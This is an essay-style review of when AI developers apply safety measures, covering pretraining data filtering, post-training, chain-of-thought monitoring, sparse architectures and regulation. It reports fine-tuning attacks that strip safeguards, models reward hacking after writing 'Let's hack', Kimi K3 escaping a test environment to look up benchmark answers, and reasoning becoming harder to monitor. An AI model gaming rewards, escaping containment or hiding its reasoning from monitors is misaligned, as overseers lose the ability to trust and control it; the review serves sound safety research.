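Developers first choose the system's architecture, or structure, which includes how it computes, what it stores and whether people can read its intermediate reasoning. They also choose its size, measured in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Then they assemble the training data, mostly text from the web, and decide what to leave out.

Pretraining is the first and largest phase of training. The model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct token more likely. Many developers finish with a shorter stage on better material, called midtraining or annealing. The result is a base model, which can continue a piece of text but does not reliably follow instructions.

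Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers give it examples of good answers, or reward the answers that people prefer, and usually train it to refuse harmful requests at this stage. At deployment, people start to use the model, and the developer can add instructions, filters and tools such as web search. If the developer publishes the model's weights (essentially its parameters), anyone can fine-tune it, that is, train it further on a smaller set of examples.

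Filters at deployment are add-on protection, since the model keeps whatever dangerous ability it has. Refusal training is harder to classify because it changes the model itself but mostly leaves the dangerous knowledge in place. Leaving a dangerous subject out of the training data comes closest to inherently safer design. If it works, the model never acquires the knowledge, much as a plant that makes carbaryl by the safer route never contains methyl isocyanate.

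### Feedback from the start of pretraining

The idea of moving safety work into pretraining goes back to *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained models of 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens and tried to stop them from producing offensive text, personal information or badly formatted computer code. In their most successful method, a program scored each sentence or line and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model still trained on the bad text, but the researchers began each of its answers with the "good" marker. The average toxicity score of its output was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining.

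They also tried adding the markers late. A model that had them throughout training produced about 1.3 pieces of personal information per thousand characters, compared with 1.8 for a model that had them only in the second half and 2.3 for one that had them only in the last tenth. The model that had them throughout also did better when another language model wrote prompts designed to extract personal information and improved them round by round. After ten rounds, it did as badly as a model given them late did after one.

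These comparisons change both the timing and the amount of marked text. The model trained with markers from the start saw ten times as much marked text as the one that had markers only in the last tenth of training, and Korbak and colleagues link the result to the amount of feedback. This may not matter to a developer, because starting early is a convenient way to give more feedback. But the experiment can't show that marking a sentence early in training helps more than marking the same sentence late.

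### Safeguards that a maths course removed

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained larger models, with 1.7 billion parameters, on 600 billion tokens. They rated web text for harm on a scale from 0 to 5. They rewrote moderately harmful text to explain the danger, and turned the most harmful text into refusals and moral lessons. They also inserted a warning tag at random points in harmful passages.

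After training, a search program used the tag to choose among several possible continuations as the model wrote. It discarded the half most likely to lead to the tag. This safeguard operates at deployment, but it depends on an association the model formed during pretraining.

All the models then had the same kind of post-training, which included safety examples, and afterwards almost none of them complied with harmful requests. A developer testing them at that point would have seen little difference between them. The researchers next fine-tuned the models on school maths problems unrelated to safety. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded after this fine-tuning.

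| Pretraining data | Successful harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten harmful text added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added as well | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons added as well | 20.0% |
| With warning tags and the search program as well | 8.4% |

This is good evidence that a difference between models can reappear after post-training has hidden it. The maths data was harmless, so the result matters to ordinary customers who adapt a model to their own work, not just to people who want to misuse it.

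Maini and colleagues also tested when to add the tags. With tags in pretraining, about 8% of harmful requests succeeded after the maths training, compared with about 30% when the tags appeared only in post-training. But the late-tag model seems to have been pretrained on ordinary web text, while the 8% figure matches the model with all the rewritten data. That data had already cut the rate to 20% without tags, so if the models did differ in this way, timing explains only part of the gap. Early tags still did better, reducing the rate from 20% to 8%, while late tags reduced it from 39% to 30%.

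### Leaving out dangerous biology

In the second row of the table, the model trained only on harmless text was the easiest to misuse. This is a problem for anyone who wants to make models safe by removing bad text. But in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that filtering worked well for the more specific goal of removing knowledge that might help someone make a biological weapon.

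The researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their filter first looked for keywords such as "pathogen", drawn from a collection of 24,453 documents on worrying areas of biology. More than 90% of the training documents passed this check, and a small classifier could then judge the rest by their content. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

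The team dropped every document that the keywords caught, 8.4% of the total, from the main pretraining data. For the final annealing stage, they made two versions, one with the classifier and one without. The classifier cleared almost half of the annealing documents that the keywords had caught, which suggests that filtering by keywords alone removed a good deal of harmless biology. The researchers found no loss on tests of unrelated abilities but warn that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests miss.

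The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous text. Before any tampering, the two methods were about equally effective at preventing models from correctly answering questions about relevant but fairly harmless biology. Circuit breaking was slightly more effective on multiple-choice questions, while filtering was slightly more effective when the model had to assess each answer separately, a test on which the filtered models did no better than chance.

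The difference appeared when the researchers tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of biology papers. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance, which O'Brien and colleagues put at more than ten times what post-training safeguards could withstand. Even fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not change the filtered models' biology scores.

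A likely explanation is that post-training leaves the knowledge in the model but makes it harder to reach, so a little further training can restore access, whereas a filtered model has to learn the subject from scratch. In this respect, post-training is like the fire insulation that worried Kletz.

Ten thousand steps is still not very much. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and someone who could afford that could probably afford to continue. The researchers think good training material would be harder to get than computing power. The documents and test questions they used cost their original creators more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material should be harder to collect. They don't know how much of it an attacker would need.

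### Knowledge and behaviour

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering worked for biology but not for harmful requests in general because it suits precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of the documents. A model needs particular facts to explain how a virus spreads, but not to be rude or to try to help with a crime. Removing examples of bad behaviour may even do harm, because the model then has less material from which to learn to recognise requests it should refuse.

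This is a hypothesis, though it fits both sets of results. O'Brien's team also attacked some of the models from *Safety Pretraining* and found that filtering out harmful text did not consistently make them harder to fine-tune for misuse. If the hypothesis is right, "filter early" is good advice only for some hazards, and developers have to know which ones.

Another weakness of filtering knowledge is that anyone can give the model the missing facts, whereas a chemical plant can't leak a substance it doesn't hold. The researchers wrote 1,000 biology questions and paired each with a research paper summary that contained the answer. Filtered models answered well, but models with circuit breaking did badly, so circuit breaking, the late measure, was more useful here.

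Combining the two gave the best overall protection, although no defence withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied papers. The researchers point out that a person who can find the right paper may not need the model's help. That is less reassuring when the model can search for papers itself and work through hundreds of them. If the model stays on the developer's own computers, its weakness to supplied papers could be an advantage, because the developer could give only trusted biologists access to a database of the missing material.

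### Is the earliest start the best?

Most of the *Safety Pretraining* team later tested timing directly in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). They again trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They introduced the rewritten text, refusals and tags at the start of pretraining, after 20%, after 60%, or never. Until then, each model trained only on text that the filter had rated safe.

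The best time to start the safety measures depended on how the researchers used the finished model. With ordinary text generation, base models were safest when the measures began after 20% or 60% of pretraining. After fine-tuning on maths, a start at 20% worked best. With the search program that avoids the warning tag, starting at once worked best both before and after fine-tuning, probably because the model had longer to connect the tag with harmful text. But even with that program, models whose measures began later were better at resisting strings of text that an algorithm had designed to defeat their safeguards.

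As in the 2023 experiments, models that started the treatment earlier received more of it. Those that started 60% of the way through training received 240 billion tokens of it, while those that started at the beginning received 600 billion. If only quantity mattered, the earliest start should always have worked best. Sam and colleagues reasonably take the mixed results as a sign that timing itself also matters.

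However, the models that "started" at 20% or 60% had trained on filtered text from the first token, and filtering is itself a safety measure. The experiment therefore compares different sequences of early measures. It does not show that a developer can pretrain on the raw web, add the same material after 60% and get the same result.

The experiment gives some idea of how much knowledge is lost through filtering. The model trained only on safe text answered 6.0% of trivia questions correctly, while the one whose training included rewritten material from the start answered 12.7%. Across seven tests the gap was much smaller, 36.1% against 37.2%. Rewriting a harmful document can preserve facts that would be lost by deleting it. The scores are all low because the models are small, so the loss in a commercial model could be quite different.

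### Stories about well-behaved AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether the descriptions of AI in a model's training data affect its behaviour. Web text includes many stories and research papers in which AI systems deceive people or seize power. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens and changed only the material about AI.

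They tested the models on 4,174 questions, each with a choice between two actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. For 2,671 of the questions, the team also generated documents in which an AI faced a similar situation and behaved either well or badly. They held out the other 1,503 questions to see whether any effect would carry over. The table shows how often each base model chose the bad action.

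| Pretraining data | Questions with related documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, even though the new documents made up only about 1% of the data. The benefit remained after post-training. When the researchers instructed the finished models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with the good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text.

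The design of that comparison favors the early measure. Tice and colleagues wrote about 2,800 documents for each of the 2,671 questions, all about the kind of failure they were testing. Their post-training examples mostly concerned toxic text and requests for dangerous help. They acknowledge the mismatch. Post-training that targeted deception and power-seeking with the same effort might have closed much of the gap.

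They then gave one model the good examples only in a final billion tokens of training, after midtraining but before post-training. Half of those tokens came from the new documents. After post-training, this model chose the bad action 15.2% of the time. The model that had the documents throughout training, with about eleven times as much of the new material, chose it 13.2% of the time. The researchers trained each version only once, so the two-point gap could be chance.

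This is the clearest evidence against a simple rule that earlier is better. A full training run took about 20,000 hours on an advanced chip, while the late measure used a billion tokens, less than 0.2% of the total. A team could try many versions of the late measure in the computing time needed for one early version, the reverse of the situation in a chemical plant. The late measure also did less damage to other abilities. The average score on seven tests was 49% for the ordinary model, 47% with late documents and 45% with documents throughout.

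Bad early material did no lasting harm either. After post-training, the model trained on extra stories about badly behaved AI chose the bad action less often than the ordinary model. This may be because post-training can correct a tendency more easily when the model has a clear representation of it, which would also help explain why training on safe text alone backfired in *Safety Pretraining*.

These results all come from multiple-choice answers. A model that chooses the honest option in a quiz may not behave honestly over hours of work with tools, and these models were too weak to be tested on such work.

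### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The experiments so far used models with at most 6.9 billion parameters. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot tried something similar on a model about 400 times larger. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it intended to publish. Moonshot announced this as worries about AI-assisted hacking grew, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

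Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of the company's own test, in which models had to exploit real software flaws. A version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. The cuts therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement:

(90.5 − 81) / (90.5 − 33.3) ≈ 17%

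The released model fails 19% of the tasks, twice the uncut version's 9.5%, but it is still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

There are at least two plausible reasons why the effect was so modest. First, Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so the cuts presumably applied only to the added training, and the model kept whatever K3 had already learned about hacking. O'Brien's team, by contrast, filtered from the start of training. Second, finding and exploiting flaws depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to improve and couldn't remove from a model it sells for coding. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of AI coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

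The case is useful because Moonshot compared versions with and without the cuts, a comparison that commercial developers seldom report. Judging how much the cuts weakened ordinary programming would also require the uncut version's score on it. The public benefit also depends on which other models are available. By Moonshot's count, a rival open model from DeepSeek solved 85.7% of the hacking tasks, so an attacker could use that one instead. K3 may also be able to find some of the removed material itself, since in August it escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

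### Late fixes and unforeseen failures

A major practical advantage of post-training is that researchers can try a fix, measure the result and try again. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave this work to AI agents, which proposed post-training methods and data for ten failures that existing tests can measure, including deception, flattery of the user and vulnerability to prompts that bypass safeguards.

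The agents ran on Claude, a model made by Anthropic. Anthropic reports that the agents found fixes for all ten failures without reducing the models' other abilities. For deception, their best method closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, while ideas from human researchers closed 20%. The methods also worked on tests that the agents had not used to develop them, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

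These results make it hard to argue that post-training is merely cosmetic. Late measures looked weak in some of the earlier comparisons partly because researchers had put little effort into them, whereas Chen and colleagues used agents that kept testing and revising. But their study compared ideas for post-training with each other, not with pretraining. Success on new questions and larger models also doesn't show that the methods would withstand further fine-tuning, which the late safeguards in *Safety Pretraining* did not.

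The agents needed a score to improve, so their method works only for failures that somebody can already measure. This limitation is worse for early measures. O'Brien's team could build a list of keywords because experts had already identified the dangerous areas of biology, and Tice's team took its scenarios from published writing on AI safety. Someone preparing the data for a new model has to guess which failures will matter months later. This is a version of the design paradox that chemical engineers face. If the guess is wrong, the developer can add a late fix or pay to pretrain the model again.

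Fine-tuning a well-behaved model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated situations. Tice and colleagues tested whether using their documents about well-behaved AI early in training would protect against this and found that it did not. They considered measures from late in training the best defences available.

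## AI architecture choices and the pressures on developers

The experiments on early and late safety measures changed a model's data or training, but not its architecture. Developers choose the architecture first, and much of their later work depends on it, so it is the closest AI equivalent of a chemical company's process route. Some researchers want developers to choose architectures partly for safety, and have proposed keeping a model's reasoning in readable text, training networks with very few connections, and building systems that answer questions without pursuing goals. Readable reasoning and sparse networks make hazards easier to find, but only the question-answering system would remove a hazard.

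### Reasoning that people can read

Nearly all leading language models use an architecture called the transformer, which dates from 2017. A transformer passes text through a stack of layers, and information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. For a result from a late layer to reach an early one, the model has to write it as a token and then read that token. Developers call this written reasoning the chain of thought.

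Suppose that a model has 100 layers. It can carry out at most about 100 steps in a row before it has to write something. If it writes 1,000 tokens along the way, the limit rises to about:

100 layers × 1,000 tokens = 100,000 steps

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, conclude that a transformer has to write out some of its reasoning when a task is hard enough. People can usually follow this text because the model learned to write from human examples. A monitor, typically another AI model, can check it for signs of trouble. Some models wrote "Let's hack" in their reasoning before exploiting flaws in their training rewards.

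Models also write out reasoning that they could have done silently. This habit can change if, for example, the developer starts to reward shorter reasoning. The architecture guarantees only that a model writes something when it can't do the reasoning silently, and even then the text may leave out what a monitor most needs to know.

Researchers have experimented with models that feed their internal state back into the network without turning it into words. One attraction is that an internal state can hold more information than a token. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 17 bits. An internal state of 4,000 numbers at 16 bits each could hold 64,000 bits, though a model might not be able to use most of them. Korbak and colleagues do not estimate how much performance developers lose by keeping to text. They advise developers to weigh the loss of readable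 reasoning before adopting such an architecture, and to explain the decision in the system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model.

Readable reasoning is already becoming less dependable, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models before their release. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The best model AISI had tested earlier could solve only problems that would take about 6 minutes. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some properties that monitors rely on are weakening faster than the institute expected.

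A bigger or better-trained model could make such a jump without any change of architecture, so the comparison with a process route is poor in this respect. The safer carbaryl route keeps its advantage for as long as the plant runs, but each new generation of transformers may need to write down less.

Developers may be able to repair some of the damage late in development. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) found that post-training can make a model's written reasoning more useful to a monitor, even in models where that usefulness had declined, though it is unclear how well the gains survive further training. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests training a second model to translate hidden reasoning into text. This would be add-on protection, and people would need a way to check the translations.

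The monitor is also add-on protection. Readable reasoning makes it work better, much as a valve whose position is easy to see helps an operator. Kletz placed that valve feature at the line-diagram stage, but readable reasoning in a language model depends on a much earlier choice.

### Networks with fewer connections

In an ordinary, dense network, almost every neuron influences many others, which makes it hard to trace how the model reaches an answer. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers at OpenAI in which most of the weights were zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained.

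They tested the models on 20 simple Python tasks, such as closing text with the kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed parts of the model until they had the smallest circuit that could still do it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well. The quotation-mark circuit had 12 parts and 9 connections. An early layer detected the opening mark and whether it was single or double, and a later layer copied that information to the end of the text.

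Another circuit detected whether a list was inside another list by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake. It did, and long lists caused the same mistake in dense models. Engineers hope interpretable designs will let them predict unfamiliar failures from a system's internal workings in this way, but these tasks were tiny, and each circuit the researchers studied closely took about a day's work.

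Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run, and think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best models. A review from November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, reports that researchers still find it hard to keep such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. Even in smaller sparse models, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found explanations for a substantial fraction of the individual nonzero weights, but not all. The fraction was much smaller in dense models.

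*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise that requires less compute. The model keeps its weights dense, but each layer must represent its information with a few features from a very large set. A model with 1.3 billion parameters took 8 to 14 times as much compute to train as an equally capable dense one. It needed 20 billion tokens to match a dense model trained on 3 billion, nearly seven times as many, and extra computation for each token presumably accounts for the rest.

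Gao and colleagues also tried linking a sparse model to an existing dense one, so that researchers could use the sparse model to study the dense one. If this worked on large models, developers could get some of the benefit by retrofitting models they already have. The results so far are preliminary.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed a more radical change in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Most AI companies are building agents, which pursue goals by taking actions. The proposed "Scientist AI" would instead form theories about the world and use them to answer questions, with estimates of its uncertainty. It could help people do scientific research, check an agent's proposed actions, and design more capable AI safely.

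Bengio and colleagues describe training choices intended to prevent an AI system from developing goals. For example, the training objective would not depend on what happened in the world after the system answered, so training would not reward it for influencing events. Developers could also restrict the system to hypothetical questions, such as what would happen if nobody ever saw its answer.

The Scientist AI proposal comes closest to substituting one chemical for another, because it aims to remove the hazard of a system with harmful goals of its own. People could still misuse the system's answers. They could also turn it into a sort of agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out its replies. If a company used Scientist AI to check another firm's agent, that agent would still be hazardous and Scientist AI would be add-on protection.

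| Design choice | What it makes easier to analyse | Measured cost | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in readable text | Intermediate steps on hard tasks | No estimate from Korbak and colleagues | Most leading models |
| Sparse weights | Circuits for particular tasks | 100 to 1,000 times the computation | Small research models |
| Sparse features | The concepts active at each layer | 8 to 14 times the training cost | Research models of up to 1.3 billion parameters |
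| Scientist AI | Theories, answers and their uncertainty | Not measured in the proposal | Proposed in 2025 |

### Hardware built for one design

The computer scientist Sara Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" in 2020 for cases where a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is the best idea. Neural networks are one of her examples. Researchers had worked out many of the main techniques by the 1980s, but the networks flourished only after graphics chips, designed for video games, proved good at the arithmetic they needed.

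Those chips are most efficient when they multiply full tables of numbers. A table with scattered zeros requires fewer multiplications, but the chip can't easily skip the zeros. Gao and colleagues think fundamental constraints will prevent networks like theirs from ever becoming as efficient as dense ones. A company could design a different chip, but like the first buyer of Higee, it would bear the whole risk of an unproven device.

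Mack and colleagues designed their network to suit existing chips. A conventional version would store a huge table of features and repeatedly fetch entries from memory, which is slow. Theirs uses a simple formula to calculate each feature from its number in the list, and most of the remaining work is dense multiplication, which these chips do well. Their results suggest that part of the inefficiency of an interpretable design comes from a poor match with the hardware, and that researchers can reduce it without waiting for new chips.

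Lock-in to transformers has so far helped preserve readable reasoning. Companies have spent years adapting their chips and software to transformers, so a rival architecture with hidden reasoning would have to be better by enough to justify the cost of switching. This protection would disappear if someone found a way to add hidden reasoning that ran well on the same chips and software.

### Competition over release dates

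An architecture that needs more computation also takes longer to train. Suppose a company normally trains a model in three months. With the same chips, a design that needs eight times as much computation would take two years, and one that needs 14 times as much would take three and a half. The company could buy more chips instead, but its rivals could use the same money to train a more capable dense model.

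In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), OpenAI argued that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors, and called for shared safety standards. It had paused both the training and the evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and said that the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. It proposed a series of thresholds that developers would cross only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. The first would concern how well people can monitor a model, though OpenAI did not specify the exact threshold.

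Developers sometimes withhold a model despite competitive pressure. According to Reuters, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, the month before its planned release, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI had already paid to train the model before the tests, so stopping the release could not save the cost of a poor design. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

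Companies write such statements partly to persuade governments and one another. A survey of the engineers who choose architectures would be better evidence, especially if it asked which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them.

### Which stage do safety rules judge?

Several AI companies have published safety frameworks describing what they will do as their models become more dangerous. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), developers specify certain capabilities in advance, test whether a model has them, and use the results to help decide how to proceed with development and deployment. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that companies justify releasing a model partly by putting an upper limit on the risk it poses.

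An interpretable architecture may get little credit under this approach. If a dense model and a sparse one both fail to help a novice build a weapon, both pass, even though the developer can explain far more about the sparse one. Layer-of-protection analysis similarly undervalues safer plant designs.

Developers could credit readable reasoning more directly. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes inexpensive scores, which any capable language model can assign, for whether people can understand a model's written reasoning and whether it includes the steps needed to reach the answer. Korbak and colleagues want developers to consider such scores when deciding whether to train or deploy a model, and OpenAI's first threshold would make something similar a condition of further progress. Korbak and colleagues accept, however, that a developer might reasonably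 give up a little readability if training directly on the reasoning made the model much safer.

Three bills before the US Congress also concentrate on existing models. They would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*, in the newsletter Transformer).

| Bill | When the government assesses safety | Control over development |
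|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent evaluation of advanced models | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | A licence for each advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government tests before internal or external deployment | Possible limits on the growth of capabilities or on inputs to development |

The SAFE AI Act would intervene earliest in model development. Under it, a federal standards centre could restrict what goes into developing a model and require meaningful human oversight of the work. As Hashim and colleagues describe them, however, none of the bills requires a developer to compare architectures before choosing one. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also take 18 months to come into force, long enough for a company to release several more models.

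Campaigners have also asked mainly for tests. A September 2026 letter published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) calls for binding standards and for independent evaluation of both models and their development. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) goes somewhat further. It warns that risks now emerge during development and calls for companies to agree on good practice for that stage, though it does not propose making this compulsory.

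Regulators have some reason to judge the finished model rather than its architecture. They can test what the model does, but the merits of an architecture are uncertain and an official could easily favour the wrong one. Hendershot had the same worry about regulators second-guessing his plant layouts. A rule could leave the choice to developers but require them to record which architectures they considered and how each would affect monitoring.

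### Plants last decades and models last months

The chemical and AI industries differ most in how often a company starts again. A chemical plant may run for 30 years on one process route, while an AI company may replace its best model within months, which gives it another chance to correct earlier mistakes.

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, according to Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer. Contributors to *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong add that this figure includes post-training, but that the largest models may have used more. Suppose that a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. Then 10²⁶ operations would take:

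10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours

At $2 an hour, that comes to about $140 million, not counting salaries and failed experiments. This is within the range EPA found for the cost of changing a refinery's hydrogen fluoride unit, $50 million to $900 million. But a refiner would be replacing equipment that still works, whereas an AI company was going to pay for a new model anyway.

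Rapid model replacement changes the earlier calculation of when to fix a possible hazard. If a fix now costs 1 unit, a company should make it when the chance that the hazard is real exceeds 1/(k + h), where k is the cost of a later fix and h is the expected harm in the meantime. If the company can include the fix in its next model for the same 1 unit, then k = 1, and the case for acting early depends almost entirely on the expected harm before that model arrives. If h = 0.25, the threshold is 80%, and the company should usually wait. If h = 9, the threshold is 10%.

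A new release doesn't necessarily reopen every design decision. Moonshot built Kimi K3.1 Pro by training an earlier model further. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. Developers can therefore improve a model several times without training a new one from scratch. Companies could have chosen a different architecture for each new model, but they have mostly kept the transformer, which dates from 2017.

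The Sonnet scores are also evidence against an AI version of the 80% rule. If capability can rise this much with almost no change in pretraining loss, pretraining does not determine most of what a model can do. Kaplan worries that a limit on pretraining loss alone would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which could bring its own safety problems.

### What carries over to the next model

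A company's next AI model usually runs on the same chips as its last one and uses much of the same code and training data. Engineers know how to find faults in a transformer and may take months to learn how to find them in a new architecture. Developers would also have to replace any monitor that reads a model's written reasoning if the new architecture didn't produce any.

Customers also help lock developers into early design choices. Once customers have built products around agents that write software or run errands, they expect the next model to do the same work faster. They would have to change their own businesses to switch to a Scientist AI. The owners of the Institute plant met a similar obstacle when they looked for a new process.

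AI models increasingly help build their successors, as Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes. A flaw in one model could then affect the next through the code the first model writes or the training data it prepares. A model with published weights can also stay in use long after its developer has moved on, because the developer can't recall every copy.

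### Decide before training or learn from use?

People who want to settle safety properties before training argue that some are hard to add later. A developer can't easily get readable reasoning from a model that wasn't built to write it down, or reliably remove dangerous biological knowledge after a model has learned it. Waiting for evidence is also safe only if the first serious failure is small enough to survive and visible enough to notice. If a highly capable model caused harm while its developer was still using it internally, a test before public release would come too late.

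The opposing view is that nobody can specify the right properties in advance. OpenAI made this case in 2023 in *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, which argued for deploying successively more capable systems and learning from each. Deployment reveals failures that designers did not foresee and gives governments and the public time to adapt. A company that commits to an architecture on a guess may spend heavily on protection against the wrong danger. Post-training fixes are cheap enough to test repeatedly, which fits Collingridge's advice to favour decisions that people can correct.

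The disagreement depends partly on the kind of failure. If a model flatters its users, the developer can observe the problem and correct it in the next version, but if a model helps someone make a biological weapon, a correction comes too late for the victims. Bad behaviour that appears only rarely, or only in untested situations, is harder to classify because the developer may not know there is anything to correct.

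To learn from a system's use, people also need to see why it failed. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Korbak and colleagues report that models' written reasoning has helped researchers find broken tests and early signs of bad goals. A developer that plans to correct its models after release therefore has its own reason to keep their reasoning readable, and has to make that choice before training begins.
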